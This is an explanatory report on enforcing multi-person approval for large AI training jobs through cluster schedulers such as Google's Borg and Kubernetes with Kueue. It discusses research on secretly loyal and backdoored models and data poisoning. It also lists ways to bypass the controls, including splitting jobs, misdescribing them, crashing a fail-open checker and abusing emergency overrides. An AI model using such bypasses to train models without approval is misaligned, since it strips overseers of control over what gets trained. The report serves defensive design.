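# Enforcing approval requirements for large AI training jobs at the cluster scheduler

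## What a cluster scheduler controls and why approvals would be enforced there

A cluster scheduler is software that receives requests to run programs on a shared group of computers and decides which run, where and when. AI companies use schedulers to divide their accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs) among research teams, which usually want more than are available. The largest training runs occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks. A company can require several people to approve such a run before it begins, but staff can ignore that rule unless something stops unapproved runs from starting. Because the scheduler starts jobs, it can also refuse to start them, which makes it an obvious place to enforce the rule.

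Engineers built schedulers to keep expensive machines busy and share them sensibly. Enforcing approvals would be a new use, though schedulers already have most of the features it would need.

### From a researcher's request to running chips

A researcher at a hypothetical AI company wants to train a model on 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs for 30 days. The company requires approval for any training job above 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the computation used to train a model is usually measured by the total number of them. Whether this job needs approval depends on how close the GPUs run to their peak speed, which someone has to estimate before the job starts.

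The researcher begins by writing a job manifest, a file that specifies the program, its settings, the data, the number of accelerators and the time limit. Google's cluster manager, Borg, has a special language for these files. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) calls the language declarative, meaning that users state what they want to run and the system works out how.

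The researcher then submits the manifest to the control plane, the services that store a cluster's settings and jobs and direct its machines. The control plane confirms who sent the request and whether that account may create jobs. It then applies rules to the job itself, the most familiar of which is the quota, a limit on how much of a resource a person, team or project may hold or use. Every Borg job has a priority and must stay within quota, according to Whittaker's summary of the Borg paper. A team could run the example job with a quota of 5,000 GPUs but not with 1,000, and neither quota would restrict what the team trained.

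If the job passes, it waits in a queue. Servers with H100s commonly hold eight each, so the scheduler has to find 512 servers, preferably close together on the network and usually all at once. In a typical large run, every GPU handles a share of the work and exchanges results with the others at each step, so a run designed for 512 servers cannot begin on the first 300 that come free. The scheduler may remove lower-priority jobs from their machines to make room. Once it has assigned the servers, a small program on each one fetches the training code and starts it, and the accelerators begin computing only then. Over the following month, the control plane checks for failed machines and restarts the job when necessary, normally from the last saved copy of the model.

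Between submission and placement, a job exists only as a record in the control plane. No chip has worked on it, and the company has spent almost nothing on it. A launch-time check, meaning a test that can refuse a job when it is submitted or started, belongs in this interval. Refusing jobs at this stage is an established practice, and Verma and colleagues list admission control among the techniques that let Borg use its machines efficiently.

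### Who might start an unapproved run

An approval rule has routine uses, such as stopping a team from wasting a month of compute on a badly configured run. It is harder to stop someone inside the company who wants a powerful model for their own ends and wants to hide this from colleagues.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest account of this threat. In its account, even dictators have needed people who could refuse to do their work, whereas AI systems that replace those people might not refuse. A chief executive could direct an AI workforce to make the company's next models secretly loyal to that executive. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, until some were in use in government or the military. Compute matters too, because senior figures influence how the company allocates it and may be able to get more of it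 for their own projects.

In April 2025 Forethought judged that slipping a secret loyalty into a prominent model would be very difficult, because it took a great deal of technical work and colleagues would notice, but worried about what would happen once AI did that work. AI is now considerably closer to doing it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figures that AI agents led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The report lists approving a costly pre-training run (the long first stage of training, which uses most of the data) among the consequential decisions that senior people still make. That is less reassuring if the danger is one of those people rather than an AI agent acting alone, which is why more than one of them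 should have to approve the run.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the "principal", without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that trained the model.

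Such a model may be hard to catch after training. The summary of *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to favour a principal under narrow conditions. Auditors who could only query the models failed to tell them from ordinary ones at realistic levels of access. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew the broad structure of the loyalty. These loyalties were narrow, and auditors who can inspect a model's internals might do better. But if testing a finished model is this unreliable, controlling which models get trained becomes more valuable.

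The same experiment also shows a weakness in any rule based on compute. Fine-tuning an existing model takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a large one from scratch, so a person could install a loyalty with a job far below 10^25 FLOP. They could also tamper with the training data of an approved run, which an approval check on large jobs would not detect. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret modifications to AI systems, cites a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

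An approval requirement in the scheduler could stop a narrower threat, in which a person or small group uses the company's own machines to train a large new model without anyone else's agreement. One reason to care about this route in particular is Forethought's argument that projects using a lot of compute carry a greater risk of producing loyalties that others cannot detect, or powerful models with no guardrails.

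Junior staff, executives and AI agents can all be in a position to try this. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to training systems and attract less attention than their bosses. Executives often have authority to override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that a company's internal models, like the employees who use them, often have access to training infrastructure and security controls. An approval rule therefore has to hold against requests from agents as well as people.

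### What the proposals leave open

Forethought recommends that AI companies adopt governance structures that spread power out, such as strong, independent boards, and that employees keep their influence over development even after AI could replace them. For security, it recommends separation of duties, code review by more than one person, and protections that hold against senior executives as well as outsiders. The closest it comes to an approval rule for training jobs is in an appendix, which suggests that "compute-intensive projects could require sign-off from more people" and deeper review.

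The appendix makes only tentative suggestions for enforcing this. One is to allow sensitive research by default, log it and review it carefully later. Another is to train AI models to decline to help with such research until several people have signed off. The second suggestion relies on the models to enforce the rule, which seems unwise when the fear is that somebody has tampered with them. A leader might also have access to a version trained to comply with every request. Forethought recognises this general problem elsewhere, when it proposes an off-switch for autonomous weapons that is more hard-coded and does not depend on a neural network generalising correctly. A check in the scheduler would apply the same thinking to training jobs, but Forethought's recommendations name no component that would hold a job back until it was approved by the required people.

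The summary of the conference paper recommends that developers treat the integrity of the training pipeline as a security problem and adopt "zero-trust governance for pipeline access, including for executives". Under zero trust, the system verifies every access request, regardless of the requester's position or location. A launch-time check would be one way to apply this principle, though the summary does not specify such a check.

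Other proposals apply controls after a model has been trained. Banerjee and Aarne call for multiple parties to authorize a model before a company puts it into production, and for independent verification that the deployed model matches the approved copy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends an oversight board for models that a company uses internally, and policies on who may use them. Both would help, but someone who trained a model in secret would already have it and would have little reason to submit it to a board.

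### Why the scheduler suits the task

A written policy does not change what the control plane accepts. If the hypothetical company's policy requires approval for the 30-day job and nobody has given it, the job still starts, because the researcher's account has permission to submit jobs and the team's quota covers 4,096 GPUs. The policy matters only if a colleague notices the job, knows that approval is missing and is willing to object, possibly to the chief executive. If AI agents prepare and submit the job, there may be no such colleague.

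A technical barrier is plausible because large training runs need so many servers. An engineer can write training code on a laptop and test it on a single server, but can't quietly borrow 512 connected servers for a month. On a shared cluster, those servers are normally running other people's work, and engineers get access to them through the scheduler. Google's Borg admits, schedules, starts, restarts and monitors all the applications the company runs, according to a 2015 summary of the Borg paper on the Muratbuffalo blog. A check in such a system covers every team at once, without relying on each team to remember the rule.

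The manifest already contains the number of accelerators, the time limit and the program to run, so the job can also be checked before it begins. An admission controller can do this check. It inspects a request after the control plane has confirmed the sender's identity and permissions, then accepts, changes or rejects it. In the example, it would reject the job if no valid approval was attached.

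An approval check in the scheduler applies only to jobs submitted through that scheduler. Someone who can log in to the servers directly or rewrite the scheduler's rules can bypass it, and a company that rents chips from a cloud provider may have machines that its main scheduler does not manage. Users can also describe a job misleadingly or split it into pieces that each fall below the approval threshold.

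### Preventing, detecting and failing

A launch-time check prevents an unapproved job from running. Other controls detect the job while it runs or afterwards, and leave people to respond. One example is compute accounting, which involves recording how much compute each job used and reviewing the records later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a version for checking on states, in which data center operators keep a registry of the workloads they run.

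The difference between blocking a job and detecting it later matters less when the job is long. If the company reviewed its records every week, it would find the 30-day run with about three weeks left and could still cancel it. A run that finished in four days might be over before anyone looked, and its owner could have copied the resulting model elsewhere. Detection also requires that reports go to someone who has the authority to act and is not the executive who ordered the run.

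To prevent unapproved jobs from starting, the company must write the rule precisely enough for software to apply it. Mistakes will hold up legitimate research while expensive chips sit idle or do less important work. A reviewer reading records afterwards can use judgement about a borderline case, but software deciding at launch mostly cannot.

When the checking system is down, a check that fails closed refuses requests until the system is working again, while one that fails open lets them through. If the example company's approval service crashes and the check fails closed, the 4,096-GPU job waits, even if five people have approved it. If the check fails open, the job starts, but so would an unapproved one. Someone could then evade the rule by crashing the service and submitting a job.

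Failing closed, which means blocking launches when the approval service is unavailable, is the better choice for enforcing approvals, but cluster operators dislike it because large jobs suffer hardware failures and need restarting. If a restart counts as a new launch, an outage of the approval service can prevent a run from resuming three weeks into training. One answer is to fail closed only for large jobs, so that an outage does not stop everyone's small experiments. This works only if some part of the system that is still running can tell large jobs from small ones. Another is an emergency override, an authorized way to skip the check in a crisis, which is normally logged and reviewed. However, if one executive can use the override alone, that executive regains the power that the approval rule was meant to divide.

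## Google's check on code before it runs on Borg

Google already has a launch-time check that can refuse jobs even from people authorized to submit them. The check, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), compares a job with rules about where its code came from and whether anyone reviewed it, and Borg does not start a job that breaks the rules. Google first described BAB publicly in December 2019. It last updated the main description in May 2024 and warns there that its systems may change.

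Google built BAB to protect user data from insiders, meaning employees who abuse their access and outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials. Without it, an engineer without permission to read customers' email could write a program that reads it, then run that program as part of the email service, which needs that access. Google designed BAB so that no employee could do this alone. Someone who secretly trains a model is a similar kind of insider, but mainly wants the machines rather than the data.

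### Four steps to a running job

A change to the email service starts with code review. Google keeps most of its source code in one central repository, where a change needs approval from at least one engineer other than its author. The owners of the affected system must approve it. Code from outside the company gets less scrutiny. Google checks that an imported version is appropriate, but often has no equivalent review of each change outside developers made.

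In the second step, Google's build system turns the source code into a program in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request builds. It also produces provenance, a signed record of the source code, the other software used, the build settings and a digest of each resulting file. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. An engineer therefore can't get harmless code approved and then substitute a different program compiled on a laptop, because the substitute wouldn't match the record. Google later turned these ideas into an open standard, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts.

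The third step is to deploy the program as a container, which packages it with the files it needs. The engineer submits a job to Borg with a configuration that names the container and lists the settings for running it.

Finally, the job receives a service identity, which is an account belonging to a service rather than a person. Other services use this identity to decide what the job may read or do. Only the staff responsible for the email service can deploy jobs under its identity. The job proves its identity with cryptographic credentials that Borg issues when the job starts.

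### How Borg refuses an authorized employee

Without BAB, the fourth step would leave a large gap, because anyone allowed to deploy jobs as the email service could run any program under that name. Trusting the service would mean trusting all of those people. In its 2019 announcement, Google described BAB as a move from this arrangement to "code identity", in which privileges are granted to a particular piece of reviewed code.

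Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, can enforce this check because it also issues the credentials that jobs need. When someone submits a job, Borg Prime consults BAB before issuing credentials. BAB looks up the policy for the identity the job would run under and checks whether the job meets it. If it doesn't, Borg does not start the job. Google specifies that the check applies even when the requester is otherwise authorized, so an engineer who is allowed to maintain the email service still cannot launch an unreviewed program as that service.

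People review the code, which is the slow part, before anyone submits the job, so at launch software only has to compare records. That matters at Borg's volume, which is more than 4 billion containers a week according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). The same design should make restarts easier, because a job that restarts after a machine failure with the same code and settings can pass the check without a second human approval.

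### Policies, daily checks and emergencies

Every service on Borg must have a BAB policy, and the service's owners write it. The default policy has the following requirements:

- Google can trace the program back to human-readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code comes from a specified place in the central repository, which generally means that someone has reviewed it.
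- The job's configuration has gone through the same review, so nobody can quietly change a setting at launch.

The policy is code, and changing it requires review too. Otherwise an engineer whose job failed the check could rewrite the policy and try again.

Owners of services that have no access to sensitive data can choose weaker rules, which might require only that the code be traceable or might turn BAB off entirely. Services with sensitive data can get similar treatment through an approved exception, though Google says this is rare. This flexibility is reasonable for protecting data but would be a poor model for training approvals, because a research team that wanted to avoid the approval rule should not be the one that writes it. Lees and Chuvakin recommend an approach that would suit an approval rule better, in which a central team manages the core policies and applies them to whole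 parts of an organization, so that new projects are covered automatically.

BAB also checks jobs after launch, comparing them with the current version of their policies at least once a day. This can catch a job that complied when it started but breaks a newer rule, or one that started under emergency procedures. BAB then notifies the service's owners. For an unapproved training run, those owners could be the people who started it, so a company adapting this check would also need to alert someone outside the team.

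The emergency procedure lets developers bypass the launch-time check, for example when a service is down and the fix has not been reviewed. BAB fails closed, but developers can also use this procedure to override it when BAB itself fails. The developer must set an emergency flag and give a written justification. BAB records the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, then notifies the team that owns the identity and Google's central security team.

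Google's general description of the procedure does not require a second person to agree before the job starts. For Google's most critical services, however, a companion document updated in June 2024 says that even emergency access needs someone else's approval, except when staff have locked themselves out.

A program that copies private email could finish before anyone reads the justification. The alert would be more useful against a month-long training run, provided the security team was willing to question a plausible emergency justification from the chief executive.

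### What BAB does not measure

BAB controls which code runs and, through the service identity, what data it can reach. Its default requirements don't depend on how much compute a job uses. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google supercomputer for AI training with 4,096 nodes. A job that filled such a machine would have to meet the same default requirements as one running the same code on a single node. Borg controls the amount of compute through a separate quota system.

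The configuration review comes closest to an approval. If the reviewed configuration includes the number of accelerators, a second engineer sees that a job will use, for example, 4,096 of them. But that engineer is probably a teammate checking that the settings work, and may not have thought about whether the company should train the model. Only one such approval is needed, and it does not expire after a single run, so staff could start the same job again months later without asking anybody.

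A bigger difficulty is that Google decides how strict to be based on the data a job can reach. This works for email, where the danger is in what the program reads, but the danger of a training run may be the model it produces. A job that trains a powerful model on public web text, without touching any user data, might therefore qualify for the weakest policy.

A company could close part of this gap by treating its training datasets and stored models as sensitive, so that only jobs with a protected identity could read them. This would stop an insider from training the company's best model further with unreviewed code. The insider could still train a model from scratch on text they had collected themselves.

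### The machine-learning exception

In its May 2024 description of BAB, Google names "iterative development of machine learning code" as a case that does not lend itself well to human review before deployment. Google says it has "alternative controls that compensate for human review" in such cases, but does not identify them.

The exception exists mostly for speed. A researcher may change a few lines of code, run an experiment and revise the code based on the result many times a day. Waiting for a colleague's approval each time would be very frustrating. Czapiński and Wolafka write in *Workload Security Rings* (2023) that BAB "greatly reduces velocity" in early development and experiments, and give the fine-tuning of machine-learning models as their example. They conclude that some jobs will always run without it.

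Training also differs from ordinary software in ways that make BAB's other steps harder, according to *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024). Datasets are often too large for people to review with much confidence. Training may consist of improvised steps across several systems, with no central record. Specialized hardware makes it hard to isolate a training job the way Google isolates its builds. Because restarting a long run is expensive, many training libraries let staff "sideload" new code or data into a running job.

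Sideloading is the most serious of these for a launch-time check. The program could change after the company approves a run, without any new job for the scheduler to inspect. BAB's daily check may not catch this, since Google describes it as a comparison with updated policies rather than a search for code that has changed in memory.

#### What the alternative controls might be

One likely approach is to keep unreviewed jobs away from important ones. Czapiński and Wolafka describe it, and Google's June 2024 document explains how it works in practice. Jobs that have neither BAB nor a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can do) may run only on development machines, while services that handle customer data run on other machines. Some better-protected jobs can run on either set of machines to use spare capacity, but they cannot create new jobs, so an attacker who hijacks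 one on a development machine cannot use it to launch jobs in production.

This protects the rest of Google from a bad experiment but does not restrict what the experiment computes. A secret training run could stay entirely within the development machines and still produce the model its owner wanted.

Other controls track models. In April 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that Google was adopting signed provenance for its models, which ties each model to the service account that trained it, so that an insider could not alter or replace the model undetected. Google was also exploring ways to reconstruct which data went into a model from its existing access logs. With complete records, a company could automatically block a model of unknown origin from production or from use in training another model. However, this block would apply only after the model had been trained, and it may not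 deter someone who has copied the model to a system outside Google's production environment.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also describe a control that would act during training. Each training job would list its inputs and outputs in advance, and a sandbox would block access to anything else. They present this as the ideal but say that full sandboxing of training seems difficult and costly.

Later publications do not fill in the missing details. Lees and Chuvakin's November 2025 article covers BAB in general and does not discuss machine-learning development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) describes how the company plans to handle severe risks from its models. Under the framework, baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions are considered enough for now to deal with insiders who might misuse a model's dangerous capabilities. The framework recommends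 a higher security level, which may include measures to prevent unilateral access, once AI has substantially accelerated AI development. Its security measures do not include a check on launching training jobs. Google may have stricter controls than it publishes, but its public accounts do not show that anything equivalent to BAB covers large training runs.

### Adapting the check to a research cluster

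The machine-learning exception is a good argument against reviewing every experiment, because a day's wait for approval would ruin an experiment that takes 20 minutes. It is a much weaker argument against requiring approval for the largest runs. These are rare and expensive, staff normally plan them well in advance, and a day's wait matters little to a run that takes 30 days.

A company could therefore use BAB's mechanism to require approvals for large jobs. Ordinary research jobs would run under identities with loose rules about code but a firm cap on accelerators. A larger job would need a special identity, and the controller would issue credentials for it only if the job had the required approvals. The cap would have to apply to all jobs running under ordinary identities combined, or a researcher could assemble a large run from many small jobs.

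Code review would become practical for these large jobs too, since the team should have finished most of its rapid experimentation by then. The company would still have to either disable sideloading for large runs or require approval for each change. Disabling it would be simpler to enforce, but engineers would probably resist because fixing a bug mid-run would mean stopping the run and restarting it from a saved copy.

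Google's experience also suggests how to introduce such a rule. Lees and Chuvakin say that Google began with a dry run, in which the system recorded violations without blocking anything. This revealed existing problems, but the operations team spent more time fixing issues than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically starts enforcing after only a brief dry run to confirm that the rules are correct. On a research cluster, a dry run of a few weeks would show how many legitimate jobs the approval rule would have stopped, before the rule left any expensive chips idle.

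## Blocking unapproved jobs in Kubernetes

Google built its check into a private scheduler. Other companies can build a similar check in Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers on a cluster. Google engineers created Kubernetes after their experience with Borg. Some AI companies train their models on Kubernetes. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how the video-generation company Runway uses it to share GPUs among short experiments, customer services and training runs that last weeks.

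Kubernetes has no built-in way to require human approval for a large job. But administrators can add rules that the control plane checks before accepting a request, and an add-on called Kueue can hold a job until people decide whether to approve it.

### A request's path through the API server

All requests to create or change something in a Kubernetes cluster go to the API server, the part of the control plane that receives requests and records the results. In the example from earlier, a researcher wants 4,096 GPUs for 30 days. The researcher describes the run as a Job, one of Kubernetes' standard object types, made up of 512 pods. A pod is a group of one or more containers that run together on one server, and each pod here asks for eight GPUs. The request then passes through five steps:

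1. The API server authenticates the sender, which means confirming who they are.
2. It checks that the sender is authorized to create Jobs in the chosen namespace, a named division of the cluster that often belongs to one team.
3. Mutating admission controllers may change the request, for example by filling in a setting the researcher left out.
4. Validating admission controllers inspect the result and accept or refuse it. A single refusal stops the request.
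5. The API server stores the Job in its database.

Other parts of the control plane create the 512 pods and look for servers to run them only after that. An approval rule belongs in the fourth step, where it applies to the job as it will be stored, after any changes.

Kubernetes enables the ResourceQuota admission controller by default, according to its reference documentation. ResourceQuota caps the total resources that a namespace's pods may request. If administrators allow each team's namespace 256 GPUs, a team cannot hold more by splitting a run into many small jobs.

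However, ResourceQuota does not distinguish approved jobs from unapproved ones. An administrator would have to raise the team's cap by hand after each approval, and until someone lowered it, the team could use the extra GPUs for anything. The cap also doesn't limit how long a team uses its GPUs, so a team that kept 256 GPUs busy for 480 days would use as much GPU time as the example job.

### Three ways to add a rule

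The simplest custom rule is a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which the API server evaluates itself. Administrators write the rule as a short true-or-false expression in the Common Expression Language (CEL). According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, the policy contains the expression, a separate "binding" determines where it applies, and an optional parameter object supplies values such as a size limit. The expression can refer to the submitted job, its previous version if someone is changing it, and the requester's identity and permissions.

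These policies cannot contact other systems, so they can't look up an approval in a company database. Kubernetes' *KEP-3488* (2022), the design document for the feature, states that they are not expected ever to do so. A policy could instead check a list of approvals copied into the cluster as a parameter object. The whole list would have to be in one object, because a job must satisfy the rule for every object that a binding selects. With one object per approval, a job that matched its own approval would fail against all the others.

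An admission webhook is a separate program that the API server contacts over the network for a decision. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* mentions calling external systems as a use for webhooks, so a webhook could query the company's approval records directly. But the API server holds the request until the webhook answers, which the guide advises should typically take milliseconds. That is enough time to confirm an existing approval, but not for three people to read a proposal and decide. The company also has to run and secure another service. The guide recommends CEL policies where they are sufficient.

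Policy engines such as OPA Gatekeeper and Kyverno save companies from writing their own webhook program. Administrators install the engine and give it policies, and the engine answers the API server's calls. Both engines can fetch data from outside services, so they could check an approval record. They can also audit objects already in the cluster, which would reveal large jobs that started before the rule existed. Like any other webhook, they have to answer quickly and depend on the network.

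### Holding a job until people decide

Kueue, which the Kubernetes project develops, manages queues of jobs that run to completion, such as training runs. Administrators divide the cluster's GPUs among queues, each with its own quota. When a researcher submits a job, Kueue keeps it suspended, so the job exists as a record but has no pods. Once the queue has enough unused quota, Kueue lets the job start and the ordinary Kubernetes scheduler chooses its servers.

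Queues can also lend each other unused quota. In an example from Kafonek and Dorsey, three teams have reserved 152 GPUs but are using 88, so a shared queue can run other work on the remaining 64. When a team wants its GPUs back, Kueue suspends some of the borrowers' jobs.

Administrators can attach further conditions to a queue, as Kueue's *Admission Check* sets out. Kueue first reserves quota for a job and marks each check as Pending. A separate program, the check's controller, then changes the mark to one of three others:

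- "Ready" means that the job has passed. Kueue starts it once all its checks are Ready.
- "Retry" means that the job cannot pass yet. Kueue gives up the reserved quota and puts the job back in the queue, after a delay if the controller asks for one.
- "Rejected" means that the job is unlikely to pass soon. Kueue deactivates it, and it stays inactive until someone reactivates it.

A Kueue AdmissionCheck suits human approval much better than a webhook does, because a check can stay Pending for days. If the approvers are on holiday or the controller has crashed, the job doesn't start. According to Kueue's *Develop an AdmissionCheck Controller*, Kueue includes controllers for getting machines from a cloud provider and for sending jobs to other clusters. A company would have to write its own controller for approvals.

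Similar approval requirements already exist for software releases. Alauda's *Manual Approval Gate for Tekton Pipelines* describes an add-on for Tekton, a system that builds and deploys software on Kubernetes. The add-on pauses a pipeline until a set number of designated people approve, and records their responses.

#### The cost of waiting

Kueue reserves quota before it runs the checks, so other jobs cannot use the example job's 4,096 GPUs while it waits for an approval decision. A one-day delay would waste 98,304 GPU-hours of reserved capacity. Kueue may also have suspended other teams' jobs to free that quota for a run that is never approved.

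The best remedy is to get approval before submitting the job, as Google's engineers do with code review, so that the controller only has to confirm it. Approvers can't easily time their decision to when quota becomes free. Kunkerkar (2026), in *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters*, points out that users see only that a job is "Pending", not whether it will wait minutes or hours. Kunkerkar's formula overestimated the waits measured on Kueue by 2.3 to 18 times.

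For jobs submitted too early, the controller can return Retry with a long delay, which frees the GPUs in the meantime. Another option is an admission gate, an annotation on the job that keeps it from reserving quota. Kueue's *Labels and Annotations* specifies that users can add gates only when they create a job and can only remove them afterwards. A researcher with permission to edit the job could presumably remove its gate, so the gate prevents idle GPUs but cannot replace the check.

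### The example job in practice

For simplicity, this example replaces the company's 10^25 FLOP threshold with a limit on the number of servers: 32 servers, or 256 GPUs.

A limit of that size would affect few researchers. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a Kubernetes-based scheduler from the Chinese company ZTE, reports that in clusters with tens of thousands of GPUs, over 90% of jobs use fewer than eight. Jobs with 256 GPUs or more are much rarer but take up over half of all GPU time.

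This policy refuses larger Jobs that have no approval reference:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: large-job-approval
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - resources: ["jobs"]
      apiGroups: ["batch"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
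      object.spec.parallelism <= 32 ||
      (has(object.metadata.annotations) &&
      'example.com/approval' in object.metadata.annotations)
    message: "Jobs with more than 32 pods need an approval reference."
```

The expression accepts a Job if it runs at most 32 pods at once, or if it has an annotation (a note attached to a Kubernetes object) called `example.com/approval`. A pod can't span servers, so 32 pods can use at most 256 GPUs on servers with eight GPUs each. The policy also needs a binding that applies it to every namespace where researchers can work and makes the API server refuse Jobs that break the rule.

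Counting pods will sometimes block a harmless job that uses many pods and no GPUs, but it works however a job requests its GPUs. Kubernetes now has a second way to request them, Dynamic Resource Allocation, so a rule that added up GPUs would have to count both kinds of request. Red Hat's version of Kueue offers quotas for Dynamic Resource Allocation requests only as a technology preview.

If the researcher forgets the reference, the API server immediately rejects the 512-pod Job with an error message explaining why. But any text will satisfy the policy, including "approved" or a made-up number, so the Kueue check has to catch false references. Kubernetes' reference documentation warns that Kubernetes does not validate the ticket numbers users put in a similar annotation to justify an emergency override.

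The administrators define that check and add its name to each queue's list of checks:

```yaml
apiVersion: kueue.x-k8s.io/v1beta2
kind: AdmissionCheck
metadata:
  name: training-approval
spec:
  controllerName: example.com/approval-controller
```

Suppose the researcher resubmits the job with the reference "TR-208". The API server accepts and stores it, and Kueue keeps it suspended until quota for 4,096 GPUs is free. Kueue then reserves the quota and marks the check Pending. The approval controller looks up TR-208 in the company's approval system and confirms that the required people agreed, ideally by checking their signatures. It also compares the job with what they approved, including the GPU count and program digest.

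If everything matches, the controller marks the check Ready, Kueue releases the job, and the 512 pods start. The controller marks the check Retry if the approvers are still deciding, or Rejected if they have refused.

The controller can also enforce the job's 30-day limit. Kueue has a label that sets a job's maximum running time in seconds, and the controller could block any job whose label is missing or set above 2,592,000.

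For security, the controller should measure every job itself and automatically pass only the small ones, rather than assume that a job without a reference is small. Only the controller's account should be able to change the check's result. Otherwise, a researcher could mark their own job Ready.

### Jobs that the rules do not cover

The policy above applies only to the Job type, so a researcher could get around it by creating pods directly or by using a JobSet, which groups several Jobs into one run. A JobSet of 16 Jobs with 32 pods each would have the same 512 pods as the example, but each Job would pass the policy. The Kueue check is harder to bypass this way because Kueue can treat a JobSet as a single piece of work, which lets the controller measure all of it.

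Neither rule counts 16 separate Jobs as one run, so the company still needs a combined cap on each team's unapproved jobs. In Kueue, that cap would be a quota with no borrowing, which would leave some GPUs idle. If the shared queue could borrow any idle GPUs, as Runway's can, someone could assemble a large run from small jobs whenever enough GPUs were idle. The controller could instead add up the GPUs in each team's running jobs and withhold approval once the total passed 256.

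New object types create more gaps in the approval rule. Kubernetes (2026) introduced CompositePodGroup in version 1.37, for AI jobs with several levels of grouping, and moved two related types, Workload and PodGroup, from alpha to beta. Administrators have to check whether the rule covers each new way of running pods that they enable.

Administrators can also overlook namespaces. Kueue's *Setup a Job Admission Policy* provides a sample policy that rejects Jobs and JobSets with no queue name, so that researchers can't skip the queue, but it applies only to namespaces that an administrator has labelled. In its recommended configuration, Kueue neither rejects nor manages jobs sent to unlabelled namespaces. This lets administrators run jobs outside the queue, but for approvals it would be safer to cover every namespace by default and list the exceptions.

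As a backstop, administrators can use ResourceQuota to set the GPU quota to zero in every namespace that Kueue does not manage. ResourceQuota counts what pods request, regardless of which object type created them, so it would also block GPU requests from types that the approval policy's author did not know about. The quota would need to cover both ways of requesting GPUs.

Inside the managed namespaces, a policy could reject any pod that requests GPUs and comes directly from a person's account. Kafonek and Dorsey report that Kueue does not count some GPU use at Runway, including debugging pods and system components, so a company would probably need a short list of exceptions.

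Kueue's accounting also has a gap, because it calculates a job's size from the resources the job requests and counts a job with no requests as using nothing. Kueue can currently start a job without waiting for a queue-wide check if it has not assigned the job a "flavor" (a type of hardware, such as H100 servers). A second sample policy from Kueue rejects jobs that request no resources, and a company that relies on approval checks should adopt something like it.

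### Changes after a job is accepted

The example policy covers updates as well as new Jobs, so if a researcher submitted a 32-pod Job and then enlarged it, the API server would refuse the change unless the Job had an approval reference. But a researcher with approval for 64 pods could raise the number to 512, because the Job would still have the required reference. A stricter policy would compare the new version with the old one and refuse any increase in size or change of reference. It should also let only Kueue's account clear the "suspended" setting, which is an ordinary field on the Job.

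Kueue has had faults of this kind. The release notes for version 0.20 describe a bug in its handling of LeaderWorkerSets, another type of grouped pods. Users could enlarge a group after Kueue admitted it and run more pods than the reserved quota covered. Another bug left jobs marked as admitted even though a check had rejected them. The developers fixed both, but a company that relied on Kueue to enforce approvals would need to install such fixes promptly and test the check, for instance by regularly submitting an unapproved job and confirming that it doesn't start.

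The company can also use a check to stop a running job. If the controller changes the check's state from Ready to Rejected, Kueue evicts the job and ends its pods, so approvers could withdraw consent partway through a run. A bug in the controller could also kill an approved run this way, losing all work since the last checkpoint. Adding a new check to a queue does not evict jobs that are already running, so a company that introduced the rule today would have to review its existing large runs by hand.

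If Kueue evicts a job to make room for another, it resets the job's checks to Pending, and the controller must pass the job again before the job can resume. The controller should therefore accept the same approval each time the job restarts, until the job has used up its approved total running time.

### When the checking system fails

A webhook that fails closed can disrupt more than training jobs. If it covers pods in general, the API server may reject replacements for pods the cluster needs, possibly including the webhook's own. In that case the webhook can't restart, because no running copy is left to approve its new pods. Outshift, a Cisco division, warns that one failed webhook request can keep Kubernetes' own components from starting and bring down the whole cluster. The cloud provider SysEleven has seen failing webhook requests congest the API server so badly that unrelated requests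 timed out, including attempts to fix the problem.

The usual precaution is to exempt the namespaces that contain the cluster's own components and the webhook. Anyone who can create pods in an exempt namespace can then avoid the rule, so few people should have that permission. Setting the GPU quota in those namespaces to zero would also help.

As a compromise for clusters with several webhooks, Kubernetes (2022) suggests making critical ones fail closed and less important ones fail open. An approval rule would count as critical.

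Combining a policy with a Kueue check avoids most of this danger. The API server evaluates the policy itself, so the policy doesn't depend on a separate service that could go down. KEP-3488 cites this as the reason failing closed is far safer for policies than for webhooks. If the approval controller crashes, its checks stay Pending. Approved runs continue, the cluster can still replace its own pods, and only jobs waiting for a check are stuck.

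That includes small jobs if their queues use the same check, so the company could give them separate queues with firm quotas and no approval check. Kueue can still fail, but its failure would mainly affect the jobs it manages.

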